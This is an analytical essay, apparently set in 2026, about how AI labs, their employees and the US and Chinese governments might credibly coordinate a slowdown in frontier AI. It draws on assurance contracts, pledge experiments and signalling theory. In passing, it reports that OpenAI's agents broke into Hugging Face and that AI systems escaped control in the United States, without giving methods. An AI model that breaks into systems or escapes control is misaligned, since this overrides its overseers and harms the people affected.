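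OpenAI made no offer either. It did not ask rivals to stop with it in September or say it would stay paused for as long as they did. It complained about the episode on 30 November, writing that it had borne "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards.

Yet Anthropic and OpenAI may have slowed by similar amounts. One of the LessWrong commenters thought that OpenAI had lost about six weeks to its safety problems in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its main American rival, and the two front-runners slowed almost equally without an agreement. Each had stopped for its own reasons and would start again when it was ready, so neither could count on the other to wait.

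## Pledges by employees and citizens that bind only when enough people sign

Nobody who signs an assurance contract has to act until a set number of people have signed. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works in the same way, charging a project's backers only if their pledges reach the target. An assurance contract could give rivals the confidence in each other that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked in the autumn. AI companies don't appear to have tried one, but campaigners have launched one for the public, and a writer on the forum LessWrong has proposed one for AI researchers.

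### Three hundred out of a thousand

Suppose that 1,000 researchers build the leading AI models, and that a six-month stoppage slows progress only if at least 300 of them join. Each researcher values the slowdown at 10 and the pay and goodwill they would lose by joining at 4. A researcher who stops alone loses 4 without slowing progress. All 1,000 may therefore keep working even if they would all rather take part in a large stoppage.

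Now an organiser asks them to sign a pledge that they will stop for six months if at least 300 people sign. The table shows the result for one researcher, depending on how many of the other 999 sign.

| Others who sign | She signs | She doesn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly 299 | 6 | 0 |
| 300 or more | 6 | 10 |

If too few people sign, she owes nothing, whereas stopping on her own would have left her 4 worse off. Signing therefore carries little risk for someone who wants the joint stoppage, and she gains 6 if she turns out to be the 300th signer. But as the bottom row shows, once 300 others have signed, she gets the slowdown whether she joins or not, so she does better by staying at work and letting the others stop.

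If she cared only about these payoffs, she would sign if 6 times the chance that exactly 299 others sign were greater than 4 times the chance that 300 or more do. With 999 other people, the chance of exactly 299 signing is usually small. A public running total helps, because when it reaches 299, everyone who hasn't signed can see that one more signature would bring about the stoppage. Requiring all 1,000 signatures would end the free riding, but then a single holdout could block the stoppage.

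### Experiments on conditional giving

Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) found in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* that removing the temptation to free ride increased contributions much more than removing the fear of giving in vain. They gave each member of a seven-person group $5 and promised everyone a $10 bonus if enough members gave up their money. About half contributed. To remove the fear, the experimenters promised refunds if the group missed its target, as an assurance contract does, and about six in ten contributed. To remove the temptation, they offered no refunds but took the $5 from those who had kept it if the group succeeded, and more than eight in ten contributed.

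Many people will do their share if others do. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr put 44 students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token put into a common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing benefited the group but left the giver with less. The students filled in a table of how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three. To make the answers count, the experimenters used the table to set the real contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group.

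Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, though typically a little less than the others' average. About 30 per cent gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' giving rose, but only up to a point, after which they gave less. If AI researchers were like these students, about 500 of the 1,000 might sign in good faith, enough to meet a threshold of 300. A threshold above 700 could not be met, because about 300 would never sign.

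Organisers can also offer signers a bonus that is paid only if too few people sign, an idea proposed by the economist Alexander Tabarrok. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas found in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (2021) that such bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by 50 per cent or more. Paying only the early contributors worked as well as paying everybody. In the example above, a bonus of $1,000 would cost an organiser at most $299,000, but it would attract people who expected the pledge to fail and had no intention of stopping work.

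An organiser can let each person set their own threshold. In the mechanism tested in *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each person names the total number of contributors that would be enough for them to join, and the mechanism finds the largest group whose conditions are all met. Suppose 100 researchers would stop work if at least 100 people did in total, another 250 if at least 300 did, and another 400 if at least 900 did. The first two groups would stop, because together they number 350, and the third would keep working. In the experiment, groups using this mechanism contributed more than groups whose members just chose whether to give.

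Participants in these experiments risked small sums, whereas a researcher who stops work risks months of pay and perhaps a career. People can still cooperate when more is at stake. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) studied a British television show whose finalists played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for an average of more than $20,000, and about half cooperated. But contestants showed little sign of cooperating more when they had reason to expect cooperation from their opponent, and conditional pledges rely on people doing so. Colleagues who will meet again may cooperate more than strangers on television.

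The bigger difference is that experimenters hold the money and enforce the rules, so nobody in the laboratory can sign a conditional offer and then back out when the target is met. The results are a better guide to how many researchers would sign than to how many would stop work.

### How the contract fails outside the laboratory

If 300 researchers sign and each has a 70 per cent chance of keeping the promise, about 210 will stop work. That is too few to slow anything in the example, and those who stop may go back to work when they see that the others are still working. At that rate, the organiser would need about 429 signers for about 300 to stop.

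The lab can also cover for the people who leave. If 300 of 1,000 researchers do 30 per cent of the work and leave for six months, the field loses about 1.8 months of progress. If their colleagues and the lab's own AI systems make up half of the missing work, the loss falls to 0.9 months. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, Scott Alexander argues that the best researchers are nearly irreplaceable and that a company facing a dozen of them would want to negotiate. He also warns that AI could start to make them obsolete as soon as next year. If so, a pledge that takes two years to fill may reach its threshold after its signers have lost their leverage.

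Employers can retaliate too. If signers expect to lose their jobs, the cost of joining might rise from 4 to 12, and a successful stoppage would leave each of them 2 worse off. The contract ensures that no signer has to stop work alone, but an employer could retaliate even before a stoppage against people it discovers have signed.

A low threshold doesn't protect signers. If the pledge took effect at 30 signatures, 30 people would stop, the labs would hardly be affected, and each signer would lose 4 for nothing. A very high threshold may never be reached, so a researcher can sign and use the pledge as an excuse to go on building models, while truthfully saying she is ready to stop.

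### The march on Washington

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, has launched a contract of this kind for the public. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *March to Stop Superintelligence* invites readers to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. MIRI will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because it thinks a small march could send the wrong message.

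By 31 May 2026 the count had reached 1,056, just over 1 per cent of the target. Another 1,896 people had asked only to be notified. MIRI was still inviting pledges in August. The page's designer had promoted it on LessWrong in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* when the count was 711, hoping that passing 1,000 would make the march seem possible and draw in others.

The low count is only weak evidence of how many people would march. The designer wrote that "conditional kickstarters are cheap", meaning that MIRI could collect pledges with little effort and decide later whether to push hard. One commenter suspected that the page mainly gave MIRI an answer for people who asked why, if everyone was going to die, it wasn't organising a march.

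Another commenter wanted to start with a march of 10,000, perhaps in San Francisco, and build up from there. The designer replied that this would take almost as much work and would mean calling in favours from famous people twice. A third commenter said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000. A higher threshold can therefore attract signers even though it makes success less likely.

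The march pledge has no deadline, and MIRI says reaching the target may take months or years. MIRI aims to give a month's notice, but one commenter said that even then he could attend on fewer than half of all days. The designer expected most signers to mean they would make a good-faith effort to come. That may be good enough for a march, because a signer who stays at home does little harm to the others.

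### A stoppage by researchers

In May 2026 a LessWrong writer proposed a much more demanding pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* Signers would promise to "walk away" from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed. The writer left both numbers open. Signers could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to the office and work only on safety. The writer took inspiration from a moratorium on mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Biologists who had pioneered the work agreed to halt it because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

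The labs listed were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring signatures at all seven reassures signers that their lab won't fall behind another, but it also lets the staff of the least willing lab block the pledge. The writer wondered whether Western researchers would still take part if the pledge left out the Chinese labs, whose employees might face consequences worse than losing their jobs if they signed.

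Organisers would first survey lab employees on whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. They would then build a website where signers gave their real names and proved where they worked. The site would show a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A", and would publish the names only once the condition was met. Signers could see from the totals how close they were to having to stop, and researchers could see that colleagues elsewhere felt the same way. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI* quotes signers of an earlier letter who thought that dividing the labs "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

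Keeping the names secret makes it harder to show that the totals are accurate. An organiser who can't check identities might count one person twice, or count people who have never worked at a lab, and honest signers would find out only after the pledge took effect. An organiser who does check them holds a list that employers would want to see. The writer had no solution and thought there was no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Signers would also need a way to withdraw, especially if they changed jobs. The survey alone would probably need approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

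The proposal lists losing a job, income and reputation among the likely barriers. A researcher dismissed while on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. According to a tracker cited in the proposal, about two thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, though many have probably become citizens or permanent residents.

A commenter raised the harder problem that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The writer replied that labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but agreed that this might not last much longer. The commenter also estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI. This supports having the condition cover every lab, though that makes the trigger much harder to reach.

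The writer expected some benefit even if the pledge failed, because a poor response would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself. But legislators could just as easily conclude that researchers weren't very worried. The writer couldn't lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted it. Nobody appears to have launched either the survey or the pledge.

### What more than a thousand employees did sign

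Two months later, employees of several of the same labs signed a much milder text, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition to the US government for tools to slow AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signers didn't promise to do anything themselves, and there was no threshold. The Decoder reported that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it.

The wording let people who disagreed about a slowdown sign the same statement. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the labs "must coordinate to slow down the race". Soares thought the statement was still "softpedaling" and objected that its opening words about a "dramatically better future" played down the chance that AI would destroy civilisation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab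 Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thought the ambiguity was worth accepting to get so many signatures.

Mowshowitz also reproduced a count of signatures by lab, which gives a rough idea of how the LessWrong pledge might have fared.

| Lab | Signers | Staff listed on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
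| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

If N had been 300, Anthropic and OpenAI would have met the condition but Google would not. Many Meta employees signed, but xAI was "conspicuously missing", so even a low N would probably have failed there. The signers had only signed a request, and presumably fewer would give up months of work. However, the signers' shares of staff understate support among researchers, because the staff totals include other employees, such as lawyers and salespeople. In October Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

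In akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026), made on the day of publication, 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous, even though their own employers endorsed the request. People would have much more reason to hide their names on a pledge to stop work, but the LessWrong proposal would eventually reveal them.

### Leaving, staying and organising

In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned publicly without waiting for others to join him. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reports that he urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to call for different conditions. Colleagues discussed his resignation in group chats and at private dinners, and some pressed their executives to pause, according to The Irish Times'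 *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). That week Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Coxon may have helped prompt this, though the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed employees at several labs.

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff encourages employees who stay at their companies to use their leverage. Alexander suggests that employees form unions or looser groups and make agreements across companies. In his example, OpenAI's managers want to build a model that is harder to monitor because Anthropic might build one first. OpenAI's staff could refuse, provided that Anthropic's staff agreed to strike if their company tried it. This is an assurance contract between two groups, with fewer people to coordinate than a contract among seven labs.

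Alexander argues that agreements between unions face less scrutiny under competition law than agreements between companies, though he admits that his example may be on the edge of legality. US law protects employees who strike over working conditions, but those who strike over a purely political demand can lose that protection. A strike to slow the AI race might count as political, but Alexander thinks the prospect of AI replacing researchers could make it a workplace issue. He also thinks companies would hesitate to dismiss dozens of scarce researchers even if the law allowed it.

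OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, in October. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company accused them of violating its policies on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers believed they were dismissed for their safety work, and Alexander thinks the accusations were probably false, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Anyone organising a pledge across several labs would need similar contacts, and would now have to consider how their employer might respond.

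## What Washington and Beijing have offered each other

A pledge among companies or their employees would leave out much of China's AI industry unless Beijing approved, and American executives say they cannot slow down while China races. Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have said that it would halt or slow AI development if the other did, though both have made statements close to that. During 2026 they also agreed to hold talks, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions.

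### Trump's case for staying ahead

In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, President Trump said his administration was considering controls on AI but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first pacing essay, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He replied that the United States was leading and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces".

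The reporter had asked only about the American industry, so Trump's refusal applied to a unilateral slowdown. He did not say how he would respond to a Chinese offer.

By November Trump sounded more flexible. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that an interviewer for CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether America should accept the risks of AI in order to beat Beijing. He said he didn't "mind guardrails" but opposed any that would put the country in "a deep second position". Taken literally, this would allow a mutual limit, since a rule that held both countries back equally would not put the United States second. But he also said, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it." That is a reason to continue while China does, and he did not promise to stop if China stopped.

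Trump was wrong that China has no guardrails. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, writes in *China is scared of AI* (2026) that most new models for the Chinese public must be registered with the government and pass a series of tests before release. Those rules mainly target political content and social harms, so he would have had a better case if he had meant rules against losing control of AI.

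The closest American statement to an offer came on 20 November, a day after Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. Trump, who now calls the technology "super intelligence", told reporters that it "may be too super". He added that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither government has announced what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. They might be rules on testing that would not slow development in either country. Trump had told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported, so he presumably means an agreement between only the two countries.

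Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American side of the talks, set out the official view in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences but would need to manage more kinds of risk together as the technology advanced, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not suggest either side slow down.

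Ten days later Bessent told CNBC that "We must stay ahead". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to "continue at the frontier". A mutual pause would limit that defence, though it would also stop the Chinese models from improving. *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reported that in July he had called China overtaking the United States the "biggest risk", above safety and job losses. The article comes from a Chinese state newspaper and attacks American politicians, but its account fits what he said in November.

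### Calls in Congress

No member of Congress appears to have proposed a pause that depends on a Chinese one. VOA reported that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wrote in November that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and that this could not wait until 2027. She did not mention China, so as worded this would be a unilateral US pause.

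US politics discourages anything that involves Chinese cooperation. Capelouto (2026) reported in May, in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, that allies of the US technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on the existential threat from AI with two Chinese scholars. A senator who proposed "we stop if they stop" would probably face the same criticism, even though the condition answers the objection that China would race ahead.

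### How Beijing answered the pacing essay

On 14 September, when a journalist asked about Amodei's essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, had already called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions".

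They had some grounds for this. Amodei had asked for cooperation with China on slowing down, but in the same essay he called a Chinese lead a grave danger and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. From Beijing, this looked like an invitation for China to stop while it was behind. Guo and the editors attacked the terms and the motive, but neither said directly whether China would slow down if the United States did.

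The Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an article the same weekend in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine under the Chinese internet regulator. The Russian news site The Insider, relaying *The Washington Post*, describes it as part of Beijing's sceptical reaction and quotes Chen's complaint that some countries use national security as a cover for denying others advanced technology. But that passage is about export controls, and Chen published on the day of Amodei's essay, so he can hardly have been answering it. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) notes that Chen also wanted China to speed up building a system for "preventing and managing AI security risks". His article shows both resentment of American controls and worry about AI, but it says little about a mutual slowdown.

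### What China has proposed

China's official proposals concern rules and control, and none mentions speed. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), the Chinese government called on all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. The call therefore covers work in the laboratory as well as use on the battlefield. But the government named no limit, so a country can call almost any programme prudent.

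Xi set out four points on global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference* (2026). That summer he also said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), his foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". Wang offered to discuss limits but did not offer to accept any.

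Beijing's most explicit condition concerned the talks themselves. On 30 August, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, demanded that Washington prove that American AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" discussions could begin, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, although Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. Either Beijing did not insist on the condition, or it did not regard the talks as substantive. Beijing can also disown the demand, because the account is not an official spokesman.

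The two sides prefer different forums too. On 28 September Guo said the United Nations should be the "main channel" for AI governance and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Trump's objection to "globalist regulation" seems to rule out the UN route. If Beijing insisted on that route, a pause would need the agreement of far more countries, as Hassabis's pause by every company and country would.

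### What they have agreed

The talks began with the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Researchers at Tsinghua University record this in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026), a collection of papers on AI in the two countries. Scholars had already done some of the preparatory work through 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security, which Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had held since October 2019. Each side had also published reports explaining its AI terms to the other.

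After Xi visited the White House in September, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent said later talks could cover protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

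Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced the result on CNBC the next day, and VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The first wording would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

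The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted passage does not mention the military. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

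| Agreement | What it obliges the governments to do | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI (May and September) | Meet and talk | Whether talks must produce any rule |
| Incident channel (September) | Set up a means of warning each other | Which incidents count, and what to report |
| Exchange of testing methods (Bessent, 10 November) | Nothing yet; Bessent "expected" it | What each side would share |
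| Human involvement in military decisions (19 November) | Nothing in writing | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |
| "Joint guardrails" (20 November) | Nothing yet | Content, date and scope |

None of these requires a lab in either country to delay a training run. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which probably made it easier to reach. A government can keep a person in the chain of command and still build stronger models as fast as it can. The United States tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the leaders met.

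The incident channel could still matter to a later pause. If either side used it to admit that its AI agents had escaped, the other would have some evidence of its rival's candor. If neither side used it, they would learn much less, since there might have been no incidents or one side might have hidden them.

### Why Beijing may see little reason to pause

Chan argues that Americans misjudge what a slowdown is worth to China because they assume the Chinese share their fears. American AI leaders think recursive self-improvement might soon take off and escape human control. Chinese companies are working on it too, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe the takeoff is far off. Chinese policymakers "seem to share that outlook", Chan writes, and concentrate on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy. He asks why they would agree to slow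 down if they don't think a crisis is near and their companies are trying to catch up with American ones.

Under the formula from Abraham and colleagues, this difference in forecasts could lead one government to keep a deal and the other to cheat. In the earlier example, a government would gain by cheating if its expected loss from runaway AI was below 2.4. Suppose both governments put the loss from runaway AI at 12. One that sees a 30 per cent chance of it in a hasty race has an expected loss of 3.6 and would keep the deal. One that sees a 10 per cent chance has an expected loss of 1.2 and would gain by cheating, though it would still prefer a deal that both sides kept over an open race. If Chan is right, Beijing might therefore sign a pause and be tempted to break it. The model assumes that both countries are equally likely to win at the same pace, which overstates the chances of the one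 that is behind.

Chan himself gives evidence that Beijing's view is changing. Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July, and a senior official at the internet regulator later warned of "extreme loss of control", citing escapes by AI systems in the United States. Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face. The head of China's main security agency warned that adversaries could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and pointed to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

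Most of these warnings are about American systems, so Chinese officials may still think their own labs are far from a takeoff. But a chip shortage in China would not delay an American takeoff. An official who fears American agents has a reason to want a mutual pause, because it would stop American labs. This weakens Chan's argument, although the same official would presumably prefer that only the Americans stop. Xi's proposed remedies are weaker evidence of interest in a pause, because monitoring and emergency response deal with accidents and don't require anyone to build more slowly.

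Chan's evidence about policymakers is also indirect, since he infers their view from their priorities and quotes no official saying that takeoff is distant. The difficulty exists in Washington too. An American pause would need Trump's consent, and he has called the fear of AI takeover a "hoax", so he has no more reason than Xi to give something up for protection against it.

Chan thinks cooperation is still possible. He recommends that the two governments put off debating a global slowdown and start by acknowledging each other's views of the risks. They could then work on dangers from third parties, such as terrorists using AI to make viruses, and from the technology itself. Bessent's possible protocols for uncontrollable agents and weapons held by non-state groups would address much the same dangers.

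## How a government can make a promise to halt believable

If Washington offered to halt AI development as long as Beijing did the same, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the offer was sincere. A bluffing government could make the same offer, so to be believed, a sincere one has to do something a bluffer would not.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, worked on the same problem in the 1950s, when the United States was promising to fight for distant allies and its enemies had reason to doubt it. Reiter (2025) explains in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that Schelling thought a state could make a commitment more credible by tying its own hands. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy should expect it to fight. A government can't make it impossible to resume AI training, because its researchers will still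 know how to train a model, but it can make resuming slower, more visible or more expensive.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

The political scientist James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can show sincerity. They tie their hands by arranging to be penalised later if they break their word, for example by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs by accepting a loss immediately, whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model of threats made in a crisis, leaders never bluff with either signal. A promise to halt is different, because a bluffer may gain more from it than a sincere government does.

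Suppose Beijing halts if it believes Washington's promise and races if it doesn't. The table shows what each outcome is worth to two possible American governments. The sincere one fears AI enough to want a mutual pause, while the bluffing one sees little danger and wants to win.

| | Sincere government | Bluffing government |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing doubts the promise and both race | 1 | 1 |
| Beijing believes it and both halt | 3 | 0 |
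| Beijing believes it and halts, but Washington races | 2 | 4 |

The sincere government gains 2 if Beijing believes it, and the bluffer gains 3. If a government can show good faith only by spending money at the start, the bluffer will match any sum the sincere government is willing to spend. Only the bluffer would spend 2.5, so Beijing should treat that payment as a sign of bluffing.

Tying hands works better because Washington faces the penalty only if it breaks its promise. The sincere government therefore loses nothing, and a penalty of more than 3 would outweigh the bluffer's gain.

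In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they reach the same conclusion. An aggressive government gains more than a restrained one from calming its rivals, so it would accept the same sunk costs and wait for an opportunity.

Sunk costs can still separate a sincere government from a bluffer if the same act hurts the bluffer more. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) traces costly signals to the economist Michael Spence, who described an activity whose cost to a seller varies with the quality of the product. A real halt in research may work similarly, because it uses up the lead that the bluffer wants most. Suppose each month of halted research costs the sincere government 0.2 and the bluffer 0.5. A seven-month halt then costs the sincere government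 1.4, which is less than the 2 it stands to gain, and costs the bluffer 3.5, which is more than the 3 it stands to gain. Beijing could infer from such a halt that Washington was sincere, if it could tell that the research had really stopped.

Patell and Guest give two reasons why even a large penalty might fail. First, AI could make a country so rich and strong that penalties which look severe today would seem trivial. This is less of a problem for a pause than for the promise they study, because a country that has only just resumed training is not yet that strong, so others can still punish it. Second, governments change. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor might see the danger differently.

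Beijing doesn't need to be certain that Washington would also pause. In the assurance game, a government that needs at least a 50 per cent chance of a matching pause would decide to pause if American actions raised its estimate from 40 to 55 per cent.

### Four kinds of cost

Quek noticed that Fearon's two signals differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether that cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. Combining these differences gives four kinds of cost. Fearon had described two, and the others are instalment costs and reducible costs. A government bears an instalment cost later, whatever it does, as when it builds a base in an ally's territory and has to maintain it for years. It bears a reducible cost now but can recover some or all of it by keeping its word.

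To test all four, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. They read about Country X, which threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When X pays | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
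|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only the reducible cost raised credibility whether it was small or large. For the other three, a small cost convinced people no better than no cost. Quek thinks this fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

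The comparison between kinds of cost is less reliable than the comparison between amounts. When the cost was 0, the four threats differed only in wording, yet their average ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That difference of more than a point is larger than the gain from raising the cost from 0 to 10 in any version except the reducible one. The participants also judged a threat to fight, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a promise to stop.

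### Would voters punish a broken pause?

Democratic leaders usually commit themselves by making a public promise and risking audience costs, the political penalty for breaking it. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz tested whether American voters would impose that penalty. His respondents read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Approval was 16 points lower for a president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing than for one who had said from the start that the United States would stay out.

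A government that resumes AI development during a pause promises restraint and then acts, the opposite of what Tomz's president did. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), with 2,226 Americans recruited online in summer 2014. Some read that the president had threatened to send troops against an invader, and others that he had promised to stay out. The researchers also varied whether he then sent troops.

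Of those who read that the leader threatened to send troops and did, 53 per cent approved. Only 41 per cent approved when he sent troops after promising to stay out, a penalty of 12 points. When he promised to stay out and did, 51 per cent approved, compared with 29 per cent when he threatened to send troops and did not, a penalty of 22 points.

A good excuse removed most of the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint. When the president cited new information that intervention was in the country's interest, and military experts agreed, 51 per cent approved of sending troops. That is statistically indistinguishable from the 53 per cent who approved when the president kept a threat. A president who wanted to leave an AI pause would probably have such an excuse, because he could announce that intelligence agencies had found a secret Chinese training run. If the finding was true, the pledge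 would allow him to resume. Voters could not check the finding, so they would probably forgive him whether or not it was true.

Levy and colleagues suggest another reason for the lighter penalty. The president had said what would lead him to carry out his threat but stated no conditions on his promise to stay out, so respondents may have taken the promise to apply only "at this time". A pause pledge that named the date or finding that would end it would leave less room for that reading.

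Even the 12-point figure is in doubt. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated the experiment in the summer of 2021. Respondents again punished a president who abandoned a threat, but they were no less supportive of one who promised to stay out and then went in. However, a similar experiment by Quek, published in 2017, found that people did punish a leader who broke a commitment to peace.

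Party loyalty might also protect a leader who breaks a promise. *Is There a Trump Effect?* describes an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition in which Republicans and Democrats penalized Trump equally for making threats and backing down. The experiment predates his presidency and concerned military threats, so it is only mild reassurance about a pause.

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) doubted that audience costs matter much outside surveys. They looked for these costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that clearly committed them, and voters cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched what leaders had said before. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Quek quotes, found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of a dozen great-power crises.

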